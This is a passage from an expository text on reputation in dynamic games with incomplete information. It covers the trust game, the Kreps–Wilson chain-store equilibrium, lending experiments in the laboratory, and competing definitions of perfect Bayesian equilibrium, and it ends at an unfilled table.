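Mixing arises for the same reason in poker. In lecture notes on perfect Bayesian equilibrium, Peck works through a game with an ace, a king and a queen. The first player bets or folds, and the second then calls or folds. If the first player always folded with the queen, an opponent holding the king would take any bet as a sign of the ace and fold, so bluffing would be profitable. If the first player always bet with the queen, the opponent would call and the bluff would lose. In equilibrium, the first player bets with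 the queen one time in three. A seller's honoured deal is a similar bluff, which works only if it is neither too common nor too rare.

The opportunists need not actually randomise. If 30 in every 70 were certain to honour their first deal and the other 40 were certain to cheat, a buyer who could not tell them apart would face the same odds.

Reputation does not require mixing either. Mixing appears here because the seller has two actions and the buyer makes an all-or-nothing decision. In Cabral's two-period model, a strategic seller chooses the probability e that the product works, at an increasing cost, while a good seller's product always works. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, so a better reputation always brings a somewhat higher price. After a success, buyers who expect effort ê raise the seller's reputation from p to p/[p + (1 − p)ê], and the seller sets the marginal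 cost of effort equal to that number. The seller does not randomize, but equilibrium still requires buyers to expect the effort the seller actually chooses, so e = ê. If effort costs e² and p is 0.3, the seller chooses an effort of about 0.30 and has a reputation of 0.59 after a success. If p is 0.6, effort rises to about 0.40, because a seller with a better reputation has more to lose.

The rule for updating beliefs about a seller must use his equilibrium strategy, even when the analyst is testing a departure from it, because observers see the seller's action but not the plan behind it. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, warn against letting the belief respond instead to whatever strategy he is considering, as if he could steer his reputation directly.

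The shortcut gives the wrong answer in the trust game. Under it, the opportunist would choose q = 3/7, the highest value that keeps p(H) at 1/2, and the second buyer would always pay after an honoured deal. The opportunist would then expect 3/7 × 2.8 + 4/7 × 2, or about 2.34. A seller who could publicly commit to that probability might earn this much. Without such a commitment, he would honour the first deal every time and collect 2.8, since the second buyer would be sure to pay. The buyer should foresee this, so this combination of strategies is not an equilibrium.

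Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, considered algorithms useless for finding these equilibria and held that the modeller has to propose a plausible set of strategies and test it. Vasal and colleagues later developed a procedure for finding some of them in games where everyone sees all actions and the players' types are independent. The procedure works backwards from the last period, solving a one-period fixed-point equation for every belief the players might hold. It then runs forward from the prior to find the strategies and beliefs that actually occur.

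The one-period equation may have no solution, as the trust game shows. Suppose the analyst starts from the last round and has the second buyer always pay at p = 1/2, which is optimal for her. Then no value of q works in the first round, because the opportunist wants to honour for certain when q is 3/7 or less and to cheat for certain when q is higher. The first round has an equilibrium only if the second buyer pays with probability 5/9 at p = 1/2, even though she is indifferent between paying and not paying.

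### Who expects a reputation to change

Before the first deal, an observer can calculate the seller's expected reputation after it. With probability 0.6 the seller honours the deal and p rises to 0.5, and with probability 0.4 he cheats and p falls to 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is his current reputation.

This holds for any strategies. Multiply each possible new reputation by the total probability of the action that leads to it. The denominators in Bayes' rule cancel, and what remains is

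p × Pr(honour | honest) + p × Pr(cheat | honest) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. The property holds because observers who expected to think better of a seller tomorrow would have reason to think better of him today.

The seller knows his own type, so his forecast differs from the observers'. An honest seller is certain to end the round with a reputation of 0.5. An opportunist who honours with probability 3/7 expects 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21. Weighting these forecasts by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.3 again. The opportunist can still build his reputation under the martingale property. If he secretly decides to honour the deal for certain, his reputation will rise to 0.5, even though the observers still expect it to average 0.3.

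Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove a general version of the honest seller's advantage. If an observer knows how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, the probability she gives to the true hypothesis cannot fall on average, and it rises on average unless the signal is uninformative. In their example, she thinks a die has a 10 percent chance of being loaded towards five. If it is loaded, a throw shows a five 20 percent of the time, which raises her probability that it is loaded to 11.8 percent. Any other number lowers it to 9.6 percent, so the average is 10.06 percent. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) extends the result from the average to the whole distribution. For any given level, the chance that her belief in the true hypothesis reaches it is at least as high when calculated by someone who knows the truth as by someone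 who doesn't.

If buyers see only noisy evidence, such as whether a parcel arrived, an honest seller can lose reputation through bad luck. Francetich and Kreps bound this risk. If the seller's reputation starts at 0.3, the chance that it ever falls below 0.01 is at most ln(0.3)/ln(0.01), about 26 percent. This guarantee, like the others, holds only if observers know the right likelihoods.

### Buyers who do not know the strategies

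In a reputation game, knowing the likelihoods means knowing what each type does in equilibrium, which is a lot to ask of a buyer who deals once and leaves. Jehiel and Samuelson (2011), in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, object that the standard analysis assumes such people have "a perfect understanding of the equilibrium strategies".

Experience might replace that understanding. If many sellers have already traded and behaviour has settled down, the second buyer only needs to know the share of sellers who honoured a second deal after honouring a first, which is one half in the example. She does not need to know about types or discount factors. On this view, an equilibrium describes a steady state in which people's expectations match what has usually happened.

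But the buyer needs to know how often each type of seller takes each action given the seller's past conduct. Jehiel and Samuelson doubt that players who appear only once can learn this. In their model, these short-lived players know only how often each type takes each action on average, and they apply Bayes' rule as though that frequency never changed.

The equilibrium of the trust game would not last with such buyers. Among 100 sellers, the 70 opportunists honour 30 first deals and cheat on 40. About 17 of the 30 who honoured their first deal get a second buyer's money, and all of those cheat. Opportunists thus honour about 35 percent of their deals overall. A buyer who applies this figure to a first deal puts p at 0.55 instead of 0.5 after the deal is honoured. The average reputation after the first round is then 0.33, although only 30 percent of sellers are honest, so the martingale property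 fails. She also expects an opportunist to honour a second-round deal with a 35 percent chance, when the true chance is zero. She would pay every time, and every opportunist would want to honour the first deal to cheat on the second.

The error can be very profitable for a patient player. Jehiel and Samuelson describe a government that faces a series of taxpayers, each willing to cheat unless the chance of an audit is at least 80 percent. In the one-shot equilibrium, the government earns 3.2. If taxpayers look only at average frequencies and think the government might be a type that audits at some fixed rate above or below 80 percent, the government can keep them nearly indifferent between cheating and complying while auditing mainly when they cheat. Its payoff per period then approaches 4.

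One response to the risk that an observer's model is wrong is to update more cautiously than Bayes' rule prescribes, which limits the damage, according to Bervoets, Faure and Renou. Another is to rely on conclusions that require less knowledge. Jehiel and Samuelson find that a sufficiently patient player can still secure at least the minimum payoff guaranteed by the standard theory, even against the less sophisticated opponents in their model. This supports predictions about a reputation's minimum value. An exact figure such as 3/7 depends much more heavily on buyers knowing how opportunists behave at each stage.

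## A finite reputation game solved, and its test in the laboratory

A two-round trust game shows how strategies and beliefs fit together, but not how much a small doubt can affect play in a long relationship. Kreps and Wilson solved the chain-store game for any number of entrants. Their solution gives a probability for every action at every stage, so experimenters could later compare it with what people do.

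### The equilibrium

A monopolist meets a series of entrants one at a time, and each entrant has seen all the earlier moves. Each entrant still gets 0 by staying out, b from an uncontested entry and b − 1 from a fight, and the monopolist still earns a whenever an entrant stays out. A *weak* monopolist gets 0 by acquiescing and −1 by fighting, as before, and a *strong* one gets the reverse. The monopolist knows its own type and adds up its payoffs without discounting. The entrants know only the probability p that it is strong.

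Kreps and Wilson count the stages backwards, so at stage n there are n entrants left, including the one about to decide. In their equilibrium a strong monopolist always fights, and everyone else behaves as follows.

- **Beliefs.** If an entrant stays out, p does not change. If the monopolist acquiesces, p falls to 0 and stays there. If the monopolist fights and n entrants are still to come, p moves to the larger of bⁿ and its old value.
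- **Entrants.** The entrant at stage n stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it. If p equals bⁿ exactly, the entrant stays out with probability 1/a.
- **The weak monopolist.** At the last stage it acquiesces. At an earlier stage n it fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it fights with probability

q = p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / [(1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹].

These formulas follow from working backwards. An entrant who expects a fight with probability f gets b − f on average by entering, so it enters only if f is below b. At the last stage only a strong monopolist fights, so f equals p and the threshold is b.

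At stage 2, a weak monopolist that fights gives up 1 now for the chance that the last entrant will stay out. If p is below b, weak monopolists must mix, for the same reason as the opportunist in the trust game. They fight just often enough that a fight raises p to b, where the last entrant is indifferent. Setting the posterior from Bayes' rule equal to b gives the formula for q.

The last entrant's mixing keeps the weak monopolist indifferent about whether to fight, as the second buyer's mixing did for the seller. Fighting lowers the monopolist's payoff by 1 now and raises it by a later if the last entrant stays out, so the last entrant must stay out with probability 1/a.

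The entrants' threshold falls as the number of remaining stages rises, because weak monopolists fight more often when they have more to protect. If a fight at stage 2 raises p to b, the total probability of a fight is p/b by Bayes' rule. The entrant enters only if p/b is below b, which means p is below b². Repeating the argument gives a fight probability of p/bⁿ⁻¹ at stage n and a threshold of bⁿ. If p is at least bⁿ⁻¹, both types fight for certain, so a fight leaves p unchanged. The belief after a fight is therefore the larger of p and bⁿ⁻¹.

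Kreps and Wilson also give a quicker argument that few entrants can ever come in. An entrant has no reason to enter unless the monopolist will acquiesce with probability at least 1 − b. A fight then has probability at most b, so it multiplies p by at least 1/b. If p starts above bᵐ, only a limited number of fights can occur before p is too high for anyone to enter, so at most m entrants have a positive probability of entering, however long the series.

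### Half and one tenth

Kreps and Wilson illustrate the equilibrium with b = 1/2 and a prior of 1/10. The table shows the branch of the game in which the monopolist fights every entry.

| Stage | p before the move | Entrant's threshold | Weak monopolist fights with probability | Total probability of a fight | Entrant's payoff from entering | p after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and earlier | 1/10 | 1/32 or less | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1/10 |
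| 4 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 7/9 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody enters before stage 4. At stage 4 a weak monopolist might acquiesce if an entrant came in, but a fight is still too likely, so this entrant stays out too. So p is still 1/10 when stage 3 begins, and there the entrant comes in. If the monopolist acquiesces, everyone knows that it is weak, and the last two entrants come in unopposed. If it fights, p rises to 1/4 and the next entrant randomises. If that entrant stays out, p remains at 1/4, below the final threshold of 1/2, so the last entrant comes in.

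An example with 100 monopolists, 10 of them strong, shows that each posterior in the table follows from Bayes' rule. At stage 3, all 10 strong monopolists and 30 of the 90 weak ones fight, so a quarter of the fighters are strong. If the next entrant also comes in, the 10 strong ones fight again, along with 10 of the 30 weak ones that fought at stage 3, so half of the fighters are strong. If an entrant had come in at stage 4, 70 weak monopolists would have fought alongside the 10 strong ones, and 10/80, or 1/8, of the fighters would have been strong.

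The table's sixth column shows the entrants' incentive to enter, which is negative where they stay out, positive where they enter and zero where they randomise. When a = 2, an indifferent entrant stays out half the time. If the weak monopolist acquiesces at stage 3, it gets 0 from then on. If it fights, it loses 1 and then has an even chance of earning 2 at stage 2. If the entrant comes in at stage 2 instead, the monopolist can fight again, losing another 1 for an even chance of earning 2 at stage 1. All these plans have an expected value of 0, so the weak monopolist is willing to mix. If an entrant came in at stage 5, the weak monopolist would fight for certain, because it would lose 1 but keep p at 1/10, which deters the stage 4 entrant and earns it 2. A strong monopolist prefers fighting in the current stage and also gains from the later entrants it deters.

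In a single encounter with the same b, an entrant comes in whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 1/10 it expects to gain 0.4. With four stages left and the same payoffs, the threshold falls to 1/16, and entering at p = 1/10 brings an expected loss of 0.3. The entrant cares only about its own stage in both cases, but with four stages left a weak monopolist may fight to deter the three later entrants.

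In a series of 20 entrants, the first 17 stay out and a weak monopolist earns 34 on average when a = 2. It would earn nothing if the entrants were sure that it was weak. A prior of one in a thousand keeps out all but the last nine. As the series grows, a weak monopolist's average payoff per stage approaches a for any positive prior, and stays at 0 only if the prior is exactly 0, as in Selten's paradox.

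The solution is also nearly unique. Kreps and Wilson prove that, unless the prior equals a power of b, every sequential equilibrium follows this path if fighting never makes a monopolist look weaker than acquiescing would. Without that condition on beliefs, other equilibria exist.

### Impatience, and an action that is never worth playing once

If the monopolist discounts the future by a factor β above 1/a, the thresholds and its own mixing probabilities stay the same, and only the entrants' mixing probabilities change. A fight must now bring an expected return of 1/β next period to make up for the 1 lost today, so an indifferent entrant stays out with probability 1/(aβ). With a = 2 and β = 0.9, this probability is 5/9, the same as for the second buyer in the trust game, which also involved giving up 1 for a possible 2.

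If β is below 1/(a + 1), even deterring every later entrant forever would not make up for the loss from a single fight. A weak monopolist then acquiesces at the first entry, and entrants use the one-shot threshold b. Between the two values, deterring one entrant is not worth a fight, but deterring several is. Reputation still keeps entrants out early in a long series, though play near the end becomes more complicated.

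In the game so far, a weak monopolist seldom takes a loss to maintain its reputation, because it plans to fight but few entrants challenge it. Kreps and Wilson also describe a version in which the monopolist and the entrant choose simultaneously. The weak monopolist now has an action that is *strictly dominated*, meaning that another action gives it a higher payoff whatever the entrant does. When everyone knows that the monopolist is weak, it never plays the dominated action in any equilibrium, however many stages the game has. With a positive prior probability that the monopolist is strong, the weak monopolist plays that action at every stage where bⁿ is below p, which in the example is every stage but the last three.

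This departs further from the one-shot prediction than deterrence did in the original game. The one-shot version of that game had a Nash equilibrium in which the monopolist planned to fight, although the threat was not credible. Here the weak monopolist spends most of the series playing a strictly dominated action, which no Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game includes. Each time it does so, it lowers its immediate payoff.

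Milgrom and Roberts reached similar conclusions in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), published in the same journal issue. In their version, as Trockel explains, the entrants are unsure what the monopolist is able to do. They think it may be a firm that can respond to entry only by fighting, which makes it a commitment type in the strict sense. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that reputation can take hold even if every entrant knows the monopolist is weak, as long as the entrants are not sure the others know it. Each then expects the monopolist to fight to protect its reputation with the others.

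*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small chance of meeting a partner who follows a cooperative rule, such as copying the other player's last move, can lead selfish players to cooperate until near the end of the game.

### Lending money for eight rounds

The first laboratory test of the theory used a game much like the trust game. In Camerer and Weigelt (1988), *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, subjects played lenders and borrowers, with one borrower facing eight lenders in turn. Each lender decided whether to make a loan, and a borrower who received one decided whether to repay it or default. The experimenters set the payoffs so that most borrowers gained from default in a single round, while a known proportion did better by repaying. This proportion, the prior for p,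 was 33 percent in one set of sessions and 10 percent in another.

Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the 33 percent sessions in francs, which the subjects later exchanged for dollars. A lender got 40 from a repaid loan, −100 from a default and 10 from refusing to lend. An opportunistic borrower got 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 if the lender refused.

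A lender therefore breaks even when the chance of repayment is 11/14, or about 79 percent. In a one-shot game only honest borrowers repay, so a lender who puts p at 33 percent should refuse. In the eight-round game, 11/14 has the same role as b in the chain-store game, and lending corresponds to staying out. With n rounds left, a lender should lend if p is above (11/14)ⁿ. The predictions below assume that the borrower received a loan in every earlier round and repaid each one.

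| Round | p before the round | Lender lends | Opportunistic borrower repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 64% | 65% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 64% | 58% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 64% | 0% |

The 64 percent comes from the borrower's payoffs. Repaying costs a borrower 90 francs, since defaulting pays 150 and repaying pays 60. A borrower who will default in the next round earns 140 francs more there with a loan than without one. The borrower is therefore indifferent between repaying and defaulting now if repaying brings a loan in the next round with probability 90/140. No later lender should lend after a default, or after a refusal in the mixing phase.

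Camerer and Weigelt found that, after subjects had played the eight-round game many times, opportunistic borrowers generally repaid early on and defaulted more often as the end approached, with the default rate rising almost steadily from round to round. Lenders often lent about as frequently as predicted, but borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than the equilibrium predicts. Lenders also sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which the equilibrium rules out.

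To explain the extra repayment, Camerer and Weigelt proposed that lenders brought a "homemade" prior to the experiment, a belief that an estimated 17 percent of borrowers with a financial reason to default would repay anyway. In the 33 percent sessions, this raises the lenders' starting p to 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67, or about 0.44. Opportunistic borrowers should then repay for certain in round 4 and start to default in round 5, when 85 percent of them would still repay.

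The estimate was also close to 17 percent in the 10 percent sessions. Camerer and Weigelt then ran sessions in which no borrower had any financial reason to repay in the last round. If everyone believed this, backward induction would rule out lending. A homemade prior of about 17 percent again fitted best. The agreement is striking, but Schmidt points out that each estimate used little evidence. Camerer and Weigelt based it only on which round first had substantial defaulting, calculating the prior that would make mixing begin there.

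### Does the extra prior carry over?

Ochs and Neral (1992) ran a harder test of the theory in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. They first reran the lending game with Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and got similar results, then reduced the opportunistic borrower's reward for defaulting.

As in the trust game, each side's mixing depends on the other side's payoffs. This change does not affect the lenders' payoffs, so borrowers should behave as before, while lenders should lend less often once mixing begins. If the reward for default fell from 150 to 100 francs, for instance, the lending probability would fall from 64 to 44 percent. This prediction is peculiar because common sense suggests that borrowers with less to gain from default will repay more, and that lenders will trust them more.

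Both predictions failed. The subjects' behaviour changed systematically with the payoffs, but not in the direction the theory predicted, and Ochs and Neral found that no homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt used could reconcile the behaviour with the theory. This is stronger evidence against the equilibrium than a gap in the level of repayment, because an analyst can always close such a gap by raising the prior, whereas the lenders' response to the borrowers' payoffs tests the reasoning behind the mixed strategies.

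Schmidt re-estimated the homemade prior from both sets of experiments, using every round instead of one. He had to allow for mistakes because the data contain many actions that have zero probability in equilibrium. In his basic model, the result of a coin toss occasionally replaces a player's intended action. These are his estimates from the last two thirds of the sessions, after subjects had had time to learn the game.

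| Experiment | Honest borrowers | Homemade prior | Share of actions replaced by a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Camerer and Weigelt | 10% | 19% | 14% |
| Camerer and Weigelt | 33% | 7% | 14% |
| Ochs and Neral, original payoffs | not stated | 6% | 1% |
| Ochs and Neral, lower reward for default | not stated | 30% | 5% |

If a homemade prior measured a stable belief about other people, it should not rise from 6 to 30 percent when the reward for default changes. Schmidt concludes that the inflated prior reflects some other, persistent departure from the equilibrium. He calls the adjusted model descriptive rather than predictive, because nobody could have known in advance how much to adjust it.

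His results give more support to the general idea of reputation. In the sessions without honest borrowers, the equilibrium with no homemade prior fitted worse than a model that treats every decision as a coin toss. With a homemade prior, the model passed his statistical tests in 11 of 15 individual experiments. It also fitted much better than a model in which lenders and borrowers randomise at fixed rates and ignore the past, so subjects were evidently responding to the borrower's record. They also made fewer mistakes with practice. In the 33 percent sessions, the estimated share of coin-toss actions fell from 30 percent in the first third to 12 percent in the last.

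Schmidt also tried to explain why lenders sometimes forgave a default. If everyone believes that actions can go wrong, as when a cheque gets lost in the post, a default no longer proves that the borrower is an opportunist. Suppose lenders think that a coin toss replaces 10 percent of actions, put p at 0.9 and expect an opportunist to intend repayment 90 percent of the time. A default then lowers p only to 0.76. Only a borrower with a good record can default once and still get a loan. However, Schmidt's tests rejected the model in 11 of the 15 experiments when he required lenders' beliefs about errors and about honest borrowers to match the actual rates.

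Results from other games were similarly mixed. Schmidt describes chain-store experiments in which Jung, Kagel and Levin (1992) found no sign of complete unravelling, even without strong monopolists. Monopolists built reputations, but they departed from the equilibrium in ways that homemade priors would not explain. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, average cooperation is high early on and declines later, as the theory suggests. But when Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) looked at individuals, only about a quarter played in a way consistent with reputation building.

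### One opponent or many

Ochs and Neral's borrowers faced the same lender in every round, while Camerer and Weigelt's faced a new one each time. According to Kreps and Wilson, this difference should not matter in the chain-store game. Their result is surprising, since a returning lender in the trust game could gain by giving up some payoff to learn the borrower's type.

The example with b = 1/2 shows why the challenge is unprofitable. Suppose a single entrant considers entering at stage 4, where it expects to lose 0.3. With probability 0.2 the monopolist acquiesces, and the entrant can then earn 0.5 in each of the last three stages, or 1.5 in total. With probability 0.8 the monopolist fights, p rises to 1/8, and the last three stages are worth 0.625. The expected value of those stages is therefore 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.8, the same as if the entrant stays out at stage 4. Because of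 the weak monopolist's mixing, the information gained from the challenge has no value to the entrant, so entering would leave it 0.3 worse off.

*Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* tested this prediction with both chain-store and buyer-seller games. Long-lived opponents challenged reputation builders significantly more than a series of short-lived ones did. The reputation builders' past behaviour predicted their next move better than it would in the mixed equilibrium, so a long-lived opponent could use what it learned from a challenge in later rounds.

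The prediction also depends on the monopolist knowing the entrant's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson analyse a version in which a single entrant may be strong too, with b above 1, so it gains from entering even if the monopolist fights. A weak entrant now also has a reputation to protect. Each side keeps fighting, hoping the other will give in, even if both are almost certainly weak and lose money in every round.

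### Teaching instead of signalling

If people do not mix as the equilibrium requires, they may be building reputations in another way. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, proposed that some players learn from experience while others exploit that learning. Learners shift towards actions that have earned them high payoffs. A far-sighted player predicts this shift and chooses actions that "teach" the learners to behave in ways that benefit the teacher. A borrower may repay early loans because lenders who have earned money by lending will lend again, even if they never think about hidden types.

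Camerer and colleagues compared this teaching model with a *quantal-response* version of the type-based theory, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. The teaching model predicted behaviour in repeated trust games better. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) made a similar comparison with 25,000 observations from 28 sessions, after measuring the share of honest or aggressive players in one-shot games. The teaching model's advantage was modest in that study, and both models did much better than chance. Chong, Camerer and Ho later refined the approach in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* and found that it fitted much better than the standard equilibrium models.

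Both models predict that borrowers repay early and default late, so a modest advantage in fit over a noisy equilibrium does not establish how people think. The larger 2002 comparison also measured what subjects expected others to do. Their expectations were extremely accurate but correlated only weakly with the beliefs implied by the models. Belief consistency partly requires accurate expectations, and people seem able to form them without the exact mixing or updating that the equilibrium prescribes.

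## Beliefs after an action that was not supposed to happen

When p is below 1/2 in the two-period trust game, some opportunists cheat the first buyer, so the second buyer can use Bayes' rule to interpret a cheat. When p is above 1/2, she can't. Take p = 0.6 and β = 0.9. If sellers of both types honour the first deal, p stays at 0.6, which is enough for the second buyer to pay. An opportunist who would lose this second sale by cheating gets 2.8 from honouring the first deal and only 2 from cheating. All opportunists therefore honour it, as honest sellers do. Cheating has probability zero, and the formula for the seller's reputation after a cheat becomes

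(0.6 × 0) / (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0),

or zero divided by zero.

### A cheat that nobody expected

The second buyer still needs a belief about a seller who cheats, because the opportunist's behaviour in the first deal depends on how she would react. Let s be the probability that she pays after a cheat. The opportunist's expected payoff from cheating is then 2 + 1.8s, so he honours the first deal only if s is at most 4/9. Any belief below 1/2 meets this condition, because she then refuses to pay. A belief of exactly 1/2 also meets it if she pays with probability at most 4/9. If her belief is above 1/2, she pays, which raises his payoff from cheating to 3.8, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

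No other equilibrium can replace it. If opportunists cheated the first buyer with any positive probability, Bayes' rule would apply again and cheating would reduce p to 0. The second buyer would then refuse to pay a seller who had cheated, so every opportunist would prefer to honour the first deal. So if we require the second buyer's belief after an unexpected cheat to be above 1/2, the game has no equilibrium.

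Which beliefs are reasonable depends on what "honest" means. If honest sellers are a commitment type that cannot cheat, only an opportunist can have cheated, so p must be 0. If honest sellers merely prefer to honour deals, they may occasionally cheat by mistake. When both types are equally prone to such mistakes, a cheat carries no information, so p stays at 0.6 and the equilibrium fails. For p to fall to 1/2, opportunists must be at least one and a half times as likely as honest sellers to cheat by mistake.

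If we suppose that 1 percent of actions go wrong, we can see where the extra cheating might come from. Out of 1,000 sellers, 600 are honest and 400 are opportunists, so 6 honest sellers and 4 opportunists cheat by mistake. If opportunists never cheated on purpose, p would be 0.6 after a cheat and cheating would be profitable. In equilibrium, about 2 more opportunists cheat deliberately, so honest sellers account for half of the cheats. The second buyer is then indifferent, and about 44 percent of the time she pays a seller who cheated. As mistakes become rarer, so does deliberate cheating, but the belief after a cheat remains 1/2.

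### When fighting looks like weakness

The freedom to choose beliefs after an unexpected action often leads to several equilibria. Different beliefs justify different responses, and expecting different responses leads players to act differently in the first place. Fudenberg and He (2017) observe that signalling games, in which an informed player acts and an uninformed one responds, typically have many perfect Bayesian equilibria for this reason.

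Kreps and Wilson give an example with two entrants, b = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3 that the monopolist is strong. The first entrant comes in, and the monopolist acquiesces whether it is weak or strong. The second entrant stays out if the monopolist acquiesced and comes in if it fought. The table shows the monopolist's payoffs over both stages when a = 2.

| Monopolist | Acquiesces, and the second entrant stays out | Fights, and the second entrant comes in |
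|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Strong | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Both types of monopolist do better by acquiescing to the first entrant. Because both acquiesce, the second entrant learns nothing, still believes with probability 2/3 that the monopolist is strong, and stays out. A fight has probability zero in this equilibrium, so the second entrant may hold any belief after one. Kreps and Wilson set the probability of a strong monopolist after a fight at 1/4, which makes entry worthwhile. The strong monopolist enjoys fighting, but it acquiesces because a fight would damage its reputation for toughness. In the main equilibrium of the same game, neither entrant comes in, and both types of monopolist earn 4.

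Sequential equilibrium allows this outcome. It requires the belief of 1/4 to be the limit of beliefs based on mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero, and this is possible if weak monopolists are six times as likely as strong ones to fight by mistake. Kreps and Wilson object that a strong monopolist seems at least as likely as a weak one to fight unexpectedly.

They therefore add a condition they call *plausible beliefs*. If two histories differ only in that the monopolist fought at some points in the first where it acquiesced in the second, its reputation must be at least as high after the first. The belief of 1/4 after a fight violates this condition, because acquiescing leaves p at 2/3.

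This condition makes the main equilibrium nearly unique. Fighting gives a strong monopolist a higher immediate payoff than acquiescing and never a worse reputation, so it always fights. A monopolist that acquiesces is therefore known to be weak, and by Selten's backward induction argument it earns nothing in later stages. The entrants' thresholds follow from these facts by induction.

Only behaviour along the equilibrium path is unique. Suppose that b = 1/2, the prior is 1/10 and an entrant unexpectedly enters with five stages left. Kreps and Wilson assume that p would fall to 0 if the monopolist acquiesced, but any value below 1/16 would deter a weak monopolist from acquiescing. If p stayed above 1/16 after acquiescence, the next entrant would stay out anyway, so a weak monopolist would have no reason to fight.

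The *intuitive criterion*, which Peck explains and which comes from work by Cho and Kreps, also rejects the equilibrium in the two-entrant example. Observers first rule out any type that would do worse by deviating than it does in equilibrium, however others respond. The equilibrium fails if another type would want to deviate once observers have done this. A weak monopolist gets 2 in equilibrium and at most −1 + 2 = 1 by fighting. A strong one gets 1 in equilibrium and could get 2 by fighting if the second entrant then stayed out. The second entrant should therefore conclude that a monopolist who fights is strong, and stay out. A strong monopolist who expects this will fight, so the equilibrium fails.

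### What each version of the concept forbids

Several authors have tried to define perfect Bayesian equilibrium precisely, and their definitions differ mainly in what players may believe after an unexpected action.

**Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium** requires sequential rationality, but it requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule only along the equilibrium path. The static benchmark is therefore also an equilibrium. With p = 0.3 and β = 0.9, the first buyer pays in the equilibrium found earlier. In this one she refuses, because she expects an opportunist to cheat if she pays. If she did pay and the seller honoured the deal, the second buyer would put p at 0.1 and refuse. An opportunist would then gain nothing from honouring the first deal, so he would cheat.

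The second buyer's belief is absurd, because if opportunists always cheat, only an honest seller could have honoured the deal. But the first buyer was not supposed to pay, so everything after her payment is off the equilibrium path, and the weak version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits any belief there. Bonanno (2010) also points out in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* that this version, which he calls weak sequential equilibrium, does not even guarantee subgame perfection.

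*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) gives the standard stricter definition, for finite games in which everyone sees all actions and chance draws each player's type independently. As Watson summarises its conditions, observers update their belief about a player's type using only that player's latest action and the earlier public history. They apply Bayes' rule from each stage to the next wherever possible, even after an unexpected action, and treat different players' types as independent.

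These conditions rule out the absurd belief. The first buyer's payment reveals nothing about the seller, so p is still 0.3 when the seller decides what to do. If opportunists always cheat, Bayes' rule then raises p to 1 after an honoured deal. The second buyer would pay, so opportunists would want to honour the first deal instead of cheating.

**Bonanno's version** applies to every finite game and is based on a theory of how people should revise beliefs that turn out to be wrong. It ranks all histories by plausibility. An action the strategies prescribe leaves a history as plausible as before, and any other action makes it less plausible. A player gives positive probability only to the most plausible histories that fit what she has seen, and divides the probability among them using Bayes' rule.

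Adding a third buyer to the game, with p = 0.6, shows what this forbids. Everyone expects the seller to honour the first deal, but he cheats. If the second buyer lowers p to 0.2 and refuses, as her strategy prescribes, the third buyer learns nothing more about the seller. The weak version still allows the third buyer to put p at 0.5 and pay half the time. The opportunist would still honour the first deal, since honouring would be worth 3.52 and cheating 2.81. Bonanno's version rules out the jump from 0.2 to 0.5, because the expected refusal gives no reason to revise the belief.

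His version still allows the absurd belief at p = 0.3. The first buyer's unexpected payment makes every later history less plausible, but the ranking may lower "honest seller, then payment" more than "opportunist, then payment". Her mistake can therefore reduce belief in the seller's honesty, even though she doesn't know his type.

**Plain consistency**, proposed by Watson, requires a player to update her beliefs separately about parts of the game she thinks are independent, such as the first buyer's behaviour and the seller's type and plans. Suppose she learns one fact about each. If Bayes' rule applies to one part, she must use it there, even if what she learned about the other had probability zero.

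At p = 0.3, the second buyer learns that the first buyer paid and that the seller honours a deal when paid. The payment had probability zero, but the probability that the seller would honour a deal was 0.3, since only an honest seller would. The second buyer must therefore raise p to 1. Watson's condition allows the third buyer's jump to 0.5, because it governs how each player revises her own beliefs and doesn't require different players to respond to a surprise in the same way.

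**Sequential equilibrium** is the strictest of these versions. An analyst first gives every action a positive probability, so that Bayes' rule applies everywhere, then lets these probabilities approach the equilibrium strategies. The equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs calculated along the way. Since the first buyer does not know the seller's type, she is equally likely to pay by mistake whichever type he is. The second and third buyers apply the same mistake probabilities to the seller, so they reach the same belief.

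| Version | Absurd belief after the first buyer's surprise payment | Third buyer's unexplained jump from 0.2 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
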